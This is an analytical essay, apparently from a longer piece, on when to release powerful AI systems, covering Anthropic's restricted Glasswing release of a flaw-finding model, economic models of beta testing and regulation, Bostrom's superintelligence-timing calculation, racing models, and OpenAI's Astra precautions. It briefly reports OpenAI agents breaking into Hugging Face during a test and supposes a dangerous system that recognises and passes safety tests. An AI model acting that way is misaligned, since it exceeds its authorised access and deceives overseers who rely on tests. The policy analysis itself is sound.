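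Anthropic gave access to organisations that could use the model for defence: eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days.

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the suspected flaws that the model had rated high or critical in these projects. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were of high or critical severity.

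Flaws had become easy to find, but fixing them was slow. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The count was early and probably missed some patches, but Anthropic also attributed the low number to an overloaded system for handling such reports.

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a general release still had to wait for safeguards that no developer had built, and that many other companies would probably have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5, which the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls the best publicly available model. The US government issued an export control directive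 to suspend all access to Fable 5 and its companion, Mythos 5. In October Anthropic announced that it would move Glasswing's members into a wider scheme for verified security professionals, which covers newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Defence or learning

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, describe Glasswing as a restricted release "designed to generate information about potential risks before wider deployment". They recall that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. They did not build their model to fit the case, since a March 2025 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* already contains it. (The 2026 version is a preprint that has not yet been through peer review.)

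Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives a different reason, saying that the company chose a small number of partners "to prioritize its use for cyber defense". It adds that the findings will inform the release of future models and their safeguards, so learning was a secondary aim. Anthropic also said at the launch that it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available and would try out new safeguards on a less dangerous model. A beta test is supposed to inform a decision about releasing the same system more widely, and Anthropic wasn't planning to make that decision.

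Anthropic had also watched Mythos find and exploit flaws, so it already knew, without partners' help, the main danger: open access would help attackers. *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the system card, contrasts this case with GPT-2, an earlier language model that OpenAI held back because it didn't know what effects the model would have.

Restricting access can reduce harm even if nobody learns anything from it, because defenders have time to repair their software before a wider release. The partners' experience also showed how slowly repairs were going, which matters for deciding when a wider release would be safe. The economists are therefore right that Glasswing produced information about risk, but their claim that Anthropic designed it for that purpose is an interpretation.

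### How many people should test a system

The model of Guerreiro and colleagues has two periods. In the first, a developer chooses how many people can use its system, from none to the whole population. In the second, it either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it. Each user benefits from the system but may harm everyone else, for example by spreading false information, and nobody knows how serious this harm is.

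Let b be the expected benefit to a user, after subtracting any harm the system does to that user. Let h be the expected harm that one more user does to everybody else. (In the paper, b is u − σᵢ² and h is (N + χ)σₑ², where N is the number of households and χ is the developer's own exposure to the harm, counted in households.) Consider a planner, meaning someone who counts everyone's gains and losses. The planner should release the system to everyone at once if

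b ≥ h.

Each user then does at least as much good as harm on average, and a full release also reveals everything a smaller test could.

If h is larger than b, each test user costs society h − b on average. The planner may accept this cost for the chance to learn. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a test with m users produces useful information with probability (m/k)^α, up to k users, when it becomes certain. The learning exponent α is between 0 and 1, so each extra user adds less to the chance than the one before. They then define the information benefit-cost ratio as

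Λ = w × E[max(b₂ − h₂, 0)] / (h − b),

where b₂ and h₂ are the expected benefit and harm after an informative test, and w is how much the second period counts relative to the first. The numerator is what each person can expect to gain if the planner releases the system after good results and withdraws it after bad ones.

If we measure everything in units of h − b, a test with m users in a population of N is worth

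(m/k)^α × Λ × N − m.

This is largest when one more user would add as much to the expected gain as to the cost, which gives

m = k × (α × Λ × N / k)^(1/(1 − α)),

or k users if the formula gives more than k.

Suppose the learning exponent is 0.5, the population is 100 and 10 users are enough to learn for certain. (The units could be thousands of people.) With a ratio of 0.1, the best test has 10 × (0.5 × 0.1 × 10)² = 2.5 users and a 50% chance of learning. Doubling the ratio to 0.2 makes the best test four times as large, at 10 users, which is enough to make learning certain.

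To see how such ratios might arise, suppose the two periods count equally, each user gains 10, and the system is equally likely to be harmless or harmful. An informative test shows which it is, so each person can expect a later gain of 0.5 × 10 = 5.

| Harm per user if the system is harmful | Expected net cost of each test user | Ratio | Best number of users | Chance of learning | Value of the test |
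|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 25 | 0.2 | 10 | 100% | 250 |
| 120 | 50 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 50% | 125 |
| 220 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.625 | 25% | 62.5 |

In the middle row, testing the system on 2.5 users causes an expected harm of 125. The test also gives a 50% chance of a gain worth 5 to each of 100 people, which is an expected gain of 250, so its net value is 125. If a harmful system would do no more than 20 in harm per user, the planner should skip the test and release the system to everyone.

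The best test shrinks as the stakes rise, but it always includes some users, however dangerous the system might be. This is because the chance of learning in the formula rises extremely steeply from zero users. Guerreiro and colleagues note that if a test has a fixed cost, the planner should neither test nor release some systems. In the example, a test that costs 100 to set up is worth running only if a harmful system would do less than 145 of harm per user, so it is worth running at 120 but not at 220. With a fixed cost, testing is worthwhile only in a middle band of stakes, as it was for the company that could buy a safety test.

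The model also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users, which is doubtful for a system like Mythos. One criminal with access might do much of the damage that a thousand could. Anthropic dealt with this by choosing its users, whereas all the users in the model are alike. Choosing trustworthy users makes a test safer but less informative, because banks and software companies won't show how a criminal would use the system.

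### If the release is permanent

A beta test has value only because of the decision that follows it. Guerreiro and colleagues represent an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight. The ratio Λ and the size of the best test are then both zero. The planner should release the system to everyone if b is at least h, and to nobody otherwise. The decision again reduces to expected value, because nothing learned from using the system can affect a later choice. In the example, the planner would release a system that might do 19 in harm per user and withhold one that might do 21, without trying either on a small group first.

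This assumes that an irreversible release leaves nothing to decide, but sometimes only part of the choice is gone. Suppose the developer can't take the system back from its test users but can still decide whether to offer it to anyone else. If a harmful system would do 120 in harm per user, each test user now causes a loss of about 50 in both periods instead of only the first. The best test size falls from 2.5 users to about 0.6, but the test is still worth about 62. The assumption that nothing is left to decide fits a developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to copy, because it then can't control who uses the model.

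### What the information is worth to the developer

Without intervention, the developer in the model releases its system too widely. It charges each user b, the most a user will pay, but bears at most one household's share of the harm, which is about 1% of the total in a population of 100.

If a harmful system does 120 of harm per user, the developer bears only about 1.2 of it. It would sell the system to everyone at a price of 10 even if it knew the system was harmful. Information about the harm is therefore worth nothing to the developer, since no test result would change its decision. To society, knowing the truth before the second period is worth 5 × 100 = 500. The developer would voluntarily limit the first release only if a harmful system did more than about 2,000 of harm per user, compared with 20 for the planner.

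Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are more optimistic than society about the risks, which makes their releases even wider. The gap also grows if users don't notice the system's effects on them, such as on their memory or judgement, because they will then pay more for it than it is worth to them.

This makes it harder to explain why Anthropic limited the release of Mythos. In a country with millions of households, a developer that bears only one household's share of the harm has almost no reason to limit a release. Anthropic's decision fits the model only if the company expected to bear a much larger share, perhaps through lawsuits or government action, or if it cared about the harm to other people.

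### Why a tax doesn't solve the problem

Economists often recommend a Pigouvian tax, which charges whoever causes harm for the damage to others. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, charging the developer for the harm after it happens is enough. The developer then takes all the harm into account and makes the same choice the planner would.

Suppose instead that the regulator gives the system a 50% chance of being harmful, while the developer says 5%. If the harm would be 120 per user, the developer expects to pay 0.05 × 120 = 6 per user. Because this is less than the price of 10, the developer releases the system to everyone, although the regulator expects 60 of harm from each user. Limited liability weakens the tax further, because a company may be unable to pay for a very large disaster.

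The regulator could charge for expected harm in advance, using its own estimate. It would collect 60 for each test user, so every developer would lose 50 per user, as society does. After an informative test, the regulator would charge nothing for a harmless system and 120 per user for a harmful one. But the optimistic developer thinks a good result is 95% likely, so it expects a later gain of 9.5 per person instead of 5. Its ratio of expected later gain to loss per test user is 0.19, and it tests the system on about 9 users when 2.5 would be best.

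Raising the charge to 105 would cut the optimist's test to 2.5 users. But a developer that shared the regulator's view would then test on only 0.7 users. The right charge depends on what each developer believes, which the regulator can't observe. Asking developers doesn't help. The charge has to be higher for optimists, so every developer has a reason to claim to be pessimistic.

### Approval in two stages

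Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should control the number of users directly. In the first stage, the regulator allows a full release if b is at least h by its own estimates, and otherwise limits the release to the number of users that the formula gives. In the second stage, it allows a full release if, given the test results, the expected benefit is at least as large as the expected harm, and otherwise orders the developer to withdraw the system. If the test produced no information, the original estimates still apply and the system stays off the market.

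The regulator doesn't need to know what developers believe. Any developer at least as optimistic as the regulator would like to exceed the limit, so it sells to exactly as many people as the limit allows. In the example, the regulator would set the limit at 2.5 users, and the developers who said 5% and 50% would both test on that number.

The rule resembles a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new products on a limited number of customers under supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the idea, according to Guerreiro and colleagues. They see a similar approach in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which provides for sandboxes, while the United States relies more on making companies pay for harm after it happens.

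The proof that this rule is best relies on the regulator's beliefs to evaluate every outcome, and those beliefs may be wrong. If the developer's 5% estimate is correct, each user brings an average gain of 10 − 6 = 4 from the start, and a limit of 2.5 users gives up nearly all of the possible gain in the first period. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides mostly agree about the risks.

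The regulator also has to estimate how quickly people learn from use, which is hard with a new kind of system. If the learning exponent were 0.1 instead of 0.5, a few users would reveal almost as much as many. With a ratio of 0.1, the best test would have about 0.8 users and a 77% chance of learning, compared with 2.5 users and 50% when the exponent is 0.5.

### Learning from use or from the passage of time

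Two earlier papers seem to give opposite advice about how fast to adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue that adoption should be gradual. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that the need to learn generally favours faster adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy whose industries can switch to a technology that improves faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the industries that have switched can't switch back, so the irreversibility effect favours caution. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In their numerical example, the chance that one is coming starts at 20%, and by their formula it falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

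In that example, the best plan spreads the technology to every industry in about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and in almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. A better technology calls for slower adoption because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage from misuse grows with its capabilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future matter more, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. Private firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a sandbox, bars the most dangerous industries from using the technology until a set date and leaves the others free to use it. Guerreiro and colleagues would instead limit how many people use it.

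Gans's argument is easiest to see in the original release decision, where the company gains 10 if the model is safe and loses 50 if it isn't, repeated over two equal periods. A company that expects to learn nothing should release the model only if the chance of danger is at most 1/6. But suppose a full release would show by the end of the first period whether the model was safe, and the company could then withdraw a dangerous model. With a 20% chance of danger, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 in the first period and 0.8 × 10 = 8 in the second. The total is 6, so the company should release the model despite the expected loss in the first period. The same calculation supports release at any chance of danger up to 2/7, or about 29%.

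If the company can't withdraw the model from people who have it, Gans's result depends on how optimistic the company is. He assumes that the chance of noticing a real harm equals the share of people who use the model. With a 10% chance of danger, the company should start with 90% of users instead of everyone. With an 18% chance, it should start with about 46% instead of nobody. (These figures and the 2/7 come from Gans's payoff formulas, because his January 2024 manuscript makes slips in solving them.)

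Now suppose a laboratory could detect 90% of unsafe models during the first period, without false alarms and without anyone using them. If the release is permanent and the chance of danger is 10%, releasing the model now is worth 4 in each period, or 8 in total. Waiting for the laboratory is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 8.5, so the company should wait. Gans compares the effect of the two ways of learning on early adoption:

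| How people learn | Release can be undone | Release is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for optimists, sometimes faster for pessimists |
| In a laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about whether learning depends on use. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however many industries have adopted the technology. They say that they do so "mostly for simplicity", and accept that early adoption may help people learn, although it may also increase the risks. Gans's main case is that nobody learns anything without use. (Neither paper considers rival developers, who might release a similar system first.)

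The right assumption depends on the risk, and Glasswing suggests that it can differ even between risks from a single model. Anthropic learned from its own tests that Mythos could break into major operating systems. Releasing it to the public would have added little to that knowledge and might have helped attackers before anyone could repair the flaws. Finding out how slowly the repairs would go required outside organisations, but a small group of them was enough.

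Gans's case is stronger for harms that depend on how large numbers of people change their behaviour. He gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but has wider effects once many people use it. Such harms may also be hard to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary schools even after they clearly harm pupils' learning. A trial in a few schools could reveal such harm early, but it would be most useful if the other schools waited for the results.

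## Bostrom's calculation on when to launch superintelligence

Testing a technology in a few schools limits the damage if it turns out to be harmful. A trial of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, might not limit the damage, because a failed launch could kill everyone. But waiting also leads to deaths, since about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a successful superintelligence might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient deciding whether and when to have dangerous surgery for a fatal condition.

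Bostrom's earlier work put great weight on the people who could live in the far future. Here he counts only people alive today and measures results by how long and how well they live. In his simplest model, the only choices are to launch now or never. He then adds safety research that lowers the risk during a delay, and finally test results that can change the launch date.

### Launch now or never

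Without superintelligence, Bostrom assumes, people alive today will live another 40 years on average. This is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. If a launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance of failure x, launching raises life expectancy if

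(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%.

At a 95% chance of catastrophe, for example, launching gives people 70 years on average, compared with 40 if nobody ever launches.

If years of life are the right measure of value, comparing expected values is enough to make this choice, because no new evidence will arrive and nobody can undo a launch.

However, few people value years of life that way. Bostrom notes that most would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. His later models therefore add a discount rate, a better quality of life after a launch, and a utility function in which extra years matter less and less. Applied to the choice between now and never, they give very different limits:

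| Assumptions | Value of never launching | Value of a successful launch | Break-even chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 40 | 1,400 | 97.1% |
| Success adds only 20 years | 40 | 60 | 33.3% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44.2% |
| Discounted, and life becomes twice as good | 18.2 | 65.1 | 72.1% |
| The same, with utility equal to the total to the power of 0.74 | 8.6 | 22.0 | 61.1% |

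The 97% therefore depends on counting a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this model would be highly misleading. The model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, if its assumptions hold. He included it because he had seen opponents of AI claim or imply the opposite. The model also can't show that launching now is better than launching in ten years, since it leaves out that option.

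### Waiting while the risk falls

Suppose that safety research removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining risk each year. If the risk is p today, it will be p × e^(−rt) after t years, where r = −ln(1 − g). Let m₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before a launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 the rate after a successful one. Launching at time t then gives people a life expectancy of

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p × e^(−rt)) / m₁.

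The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years.

Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives the best date. If P is the risk at a given moment, people should keep waiting as long as

r × P + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − P).

The left side is the yearly fall in the risk, plus a very small term for the life people enjoy while they wait. The right side is the yearly chance of dying and so missing a launch that would have succeeded. Rearranging shows that people should launch as soon as the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

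If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk has reached 18.6%. About 21% of people die in the meantime, but average life expectancy is about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.4% | None | None | 16.9 years |
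| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in place of 31.4. A reader who recalculated it found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.)

The best wait is short when research lowers the risk either very slowly or very quickly. At 1% a year, an initial risk of 50% falls by only half a percentage point in the first year, while 2.5% of people die, so waiting is not worth it. At 99% a year, waiting is very valuable at first, but within a year there is hardly any risk left to remove. With an initial risk of 50%, the best wait is longest, about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7% or 8% a year.

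When progress is slow, the best launch date also depends heavily on how people value the future. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in Bostrom's basic model is to launch at once. With a 3% discount rate, it is to wait 29.1 years, because the centuries of life that a launch could add count for less. If life after the launch would be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once, and with diminishing value for extra years it is to wait 4.4 years. When the risk falls by half each year, the best wait stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years under the same changes.

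Bostrom doubts that progress would be steady and expects a burst once developers have a finished system to examine. In one of his scenarios, the risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. With an initial risk of 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends.

Bostrom therefore advises going "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system were still 20 years away and research until then lowered the risk by 5% a year, people would do best to skip those 20 years, if they could, and then pause for 1.3 years. The advice depends on a guess about when safety research works best. If researchers can learn most of what they need from weaker systems, hurrying past those systems would waste the easiest chance to reduce the risk.

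### Letting tests decide the date

In the models so far, the risk falls on a known schedule, so people can choose a launch date in advance. They can do so even without knowing the initial risk, because E(t) is linear in p and only the average of p matters. Bostrom's most elaborate model makes the initial risk unknown and adds tests. The risk when the system is finished could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, so the average is 50%.

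Developers run a test each time research has removed another 20% of the remaining risk. If the true risk at that moment is R, the system fails the test with probability R. The tests therefore help developers tell a very dangerous system from a fairly safe one, but are little help in telling a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

In the scenario above, the first test comes after about two months, when the average risk has fallen to 40%. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the average risk to 23.8% and a failure raises it to 64.3%.

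This is a partially observed Markov decision process. The system's true risk is hidden, so the planner acts on the time and the current probabilities of the seven possibilities. Every 0.05 years, the planner either launches or waits. Bostrom works backwards from a distant final date, comparing the value of launching at each point with the average value of continuing. The planner can value an immediate launch from the average risk alone. To value waiting, the planner needs all seven probabilities, because they determine what the next tests are likely to show.

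The solution is a policy that launches early after repeated passes and late after repeated failures. In the same scenario, the average wait is 1.4 years if the initial risk was really 1%, 4.9 years if it was 50% and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Bostrom compares this kind of policy with the best fixed date in eight scenarios, including these four:

| Research before the system exists | Yearly progress in the five-year phase | Wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk with tests | Gain in expected value |
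|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3.9 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
| None | 10% | 6.3 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |
| 5 years at 10% | 10% | 1.5 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.71% |
| 20 years at 10% | 10% | 0.3 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

The gain has the same source as the quasi-option value of the Paris forest, since no decisions remain after a launch. But testing doesn't always delay the launch or reduce the risk. In the second row, it brings the average launch forward by two years and slightly raises the average risk. The policy still does better because it avoids a six-year wait for a system that was probably safe much earlier.

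Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to the tests being infrequent and weak. Using his formula for the first row, learning the exact initial risk at the start would raise expected value by about 5.8%, so even these tests provide about three-fifths of that. (The waits without tests match his formula with 3% discounting and no improvement in the quality of life.)

The model also assumes that dangerous systems fail more tests than safe ones. If a dangerous system recognised the tests and always passed them, following the policy would mean launching it before the fixed date. Bostrom stresses that the people in charge must be willing and able to act on the results.

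### Counting only people alive today

Many readers objected to leaving out future generations. Jan Kulveit pointed out that existing people want things that a count of healthy years doesn't include, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the restriction to existing people as the correct view, all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out the implications of one part at a time. Oliver Habryka answered that much of the paper omits this qualification, for example where it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence.

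One reader calculated how much the restriction to existing people matters. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait for existing people is 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If they cared enough about future generations to give up 10% of that, they could wait about 11 years and still expect to live roughly 1,008 years. By Bostrom's formula, the longer wait cuts the risk of extinction at launch by about two-thirds, from 18.6% to about 6.3%.

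Another reader asked whether people would accept a launch that was certain to kill 97% of them and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The expected number of life-years is the same as in a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the offer horrifying, though it is better for humanity's future than the gamble because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, and that it leaves the survivors and the dead with very unequal outcomes. Both points are fair, but they are also reasons to doubt that expected life-years measure everything people care about in a launch.

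### Other routes to a longer life

Bostrom's calculation assumes that only superintelligence could defeat ageing. If ordinary medicine might also do so, people now alive have a life expectancy of more than 40 years without a launch. Suppose medicine has a 10% chance of raising it to 1,400 years. Life expectancy without superintelligence is then 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the break-even chance of catastrophe falls from 97.1% to 87.4%. If medicine has a 50% chance, the break-even point falls to 48.6%.

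Bostrom considers what would happen if death rates fell sharply just as the system was finished. In the scenario with the burst of progress, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years for an initial risk of 50%, and from 6.3 to 18 years for a risk of 80%. But as one reader complained, he never estimates how likely such a fall in death rates is, although he models the pace of safety research in detail.

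He replied with reasons for pessimism but gave no figure. Progress in longevity medicine has been slow, and hardly anyone has signed up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. He accepted that success in either would justify a longer wait. He also warned that nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill many people before superintelligence arrives. If the death rate doubled once the system was finished, the best pause for a risk of 80% would be 2.6 years instead of 6.3.

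### Nobody agreed to the operation

A surgical patient risks only their own life and can refuse. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anybody builds superintelligence. He expects most people would reject even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000.

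In the online discussion, Bostrom said that analyzing the trade-offs can inform the choice regardless of who should make it, just as it can inform a patient's decision about surgery. That supports doing the calculation but doesn't give a developer permission to act on it. The surgery analogy is also weaker for a group, because people's interests conflict. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

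Under Bostrom's formula, people with different life expectancies could prefer very different launch dates. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live would want to launch after about four months, while someone with 60 years left would want to wait almost 13 years. Launching after 9.4 years, the best date on average, would be too late for many of the first group and would expose the second to more risk than they would choose. Averaging over one person's possible futures avoids this problem, because the same person gains in some and loses in others.

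Häggström also worries that policymakers will treat the results as advice, although Bostrom says that they don't by themselves support any particular policy. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as coming too early, pushing work into secret or military programmes, or becoming permanent. None of these appears in his formulas, so his calculation of the best waiting times assumes that a pause works as planned.

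### When nobody knows how well safety research works

In Bostrom's calculation, the planner learns from tests how dangerous the system is but knows in advance how quickly research will make it safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes that speed the main unknown. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up. Gan asks how productive safety research must be for both promises to hold.

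Gan's example takes its figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Before any safety research, just operating the final model would carry about 57 times the risk that the ceiling allows, so the lab would have to halve that risk about 5.8 times. If it put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, for a total of about 17 months. The lab has at most 30 months, so it cannot keep both promises if research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

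One plan that works at 69% productivity is to spend the first year entirely on safety and then repeat the full-speed schedule. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the lab needs only an eighth of it for the original schedule, instead of half, and can use the rest for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe is then 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of preparation would be enough and customers would lose only 4.1%. Evidence about the productivity of safety research can therefore be valuable even if it reveals nothing new about the model.

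The regulator can't just use the average productivity. In Gan's example, a one-year pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Suppose instead that research is equally likely to be twice as productive or to achieve nothing. The average productivity is the same, but the chance of catastrophe after the pause is about 17% or 76%, which averages 46% rather than 40%. Gan's regulator avoids averaging by keeping its promises at every level of productivity it can't rule out, much as the worst-case rule does for Ellsberg's urn.

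Gan also separates two dangers that Bostrom combines in a single launch. Operating a model carries a risk for every month it runs, while training a stronger one carries a risk for each step up in capability. A pause stops the training risk, but the operating risk continues. Waiting a year with the first model adds only a small risk, less than 2 percentage points, to the chance of catastrophe. At the end of the full-speed schedule, operating the model during a one-month pause would carry about a 45% chance of catastrophe if the model's safety didn't improve.

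This complicates Bostrom's advice to pause late. He assumes that people can study a finished system without exposing themselves to it, so they face only ordinary dangers during the pause. If developers keep using the system while they study it, a late pause may be the most dangerous kind. Gan's figures are illustrative and rest on forecasters' judgments, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

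### When a rival may launch first

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two competitors racing to deploy an AI that would give the winner a decisive advantage and leave the loser with almost nothing. A catastrophe would harm both equally, whoever caused it. Tan argues that the size of the catastrophe then has no effect on when they deploy.

A simplified version with invented figures shows why. Suppose a launch has a 50% chance of success, worth 10 to the winner, and a 50% chance of a catastrophe, worth −100 to each side. If one side holds back, the other will certainly launch. Launching is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, and holding back is worth −0.5 × 100 = −50. Each side therefore launches, although both would get 0 if neither did. If a catastrophe is worth −1,000 instead, the values become −495 and −500, and each side still launches. Tan calls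 the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

But the catastrophe cancels out only because the rival is certain to launch. If the rival would launch with probability k, holding back is worth −50k, and launching is better only if k is above 90%. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, k has to be above 99%, so a worse catastrophe does discourage launching when the rival might hold back. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can agree to hold back if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the value of winning. They study whether to cooperate before a race begins, whereas Tan assumes that the race is already under way and the rival will keep accelerating.

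The cancellation also requires the rival's launch to be as dangerous as one's own. If holding back let the rival launch a system with a 60% chance of catastrophe, a careful developer would have another reason to go first. If the rival's system had only a 40% chance, holding back would be worth −40 and be the better choice.

Tan proposes two remedies. One is to share the prize, which reduces the reward for going first. In the example with a loss of 100, if the prize were shared equally and the rival was certain to launch, launching and holding back would both be worth −47.5, so any real chance that the rival would also hold back would be enough reason to wait. The other remedy is to make whoever launches pay for the harm. Tan argues that liability would deter unsafe launches even though nobody could collect damages after human extinction, because the same failures could cause smaller disasters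 for which courts could make the developer pay.

A developer that is ahead can also wait for its rivals to catch up, without any agreement. Bostrom finds such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and can't become permanent. He estimates that current leads are a few months long. In his scenario with a burst of early progress, the first four months of waiting would lower an initial risk of 50% to about 35%, and the next four would lower it only to about 32%.

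## OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers already have to decide how long to hold back systems far weaker than the ones Bostrom has in mind. In 2026 OpenAI delayed parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra before releasing the model in September. It then cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI published much of its evidence, but it doesn't appear to have published an expected-value calculation for either decision. The calculations here therefore use invented probabilities, costs and losses. They can show whether a decision makes sense under given assumptions, but not how OpenAI reached it.

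### A danger OpenAI couldn't rule out

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have safeguards in place before it releases a model whose capacity for severe harm reaches the level called High. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

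On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Its evidence was a few days of internal test results and some expert assessments. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High at most.

OpenAI chose a response between stopping all work on Astra and carrying on as before until the tests gave a clear answer. It paused only the internal work that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and it began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. It also kept testing the model and planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test it too.

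It is hard to separate how much this precaution set OpenAI back from how much an earlier accident did. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that did not involve Astra. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the August announcement, but we can't say how much of that time was delay without knowing when it would otherwise have released it.

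### When to treat a possible danger as real

OpenAI in effect followed the rule "if danger cannot be ruled out, treat it as present". Suppose safeguards cost C whether or not a model is dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model without them does L of harm. If the chance of danger is p and the safeguards prevent all the harm, a company that uses them loses C, while one that doesn't loses p × L on average. Safeguards are therefore worthwhile if

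p > C / L.

If safeguards cost 1 and the harm is 50, they pay for themselves at any chance of danger above 2%. With no safeguards available, the limit is the 1/6 from the original release decision, above which the company should withhold the model. Both limits fall as the potential harm rises:

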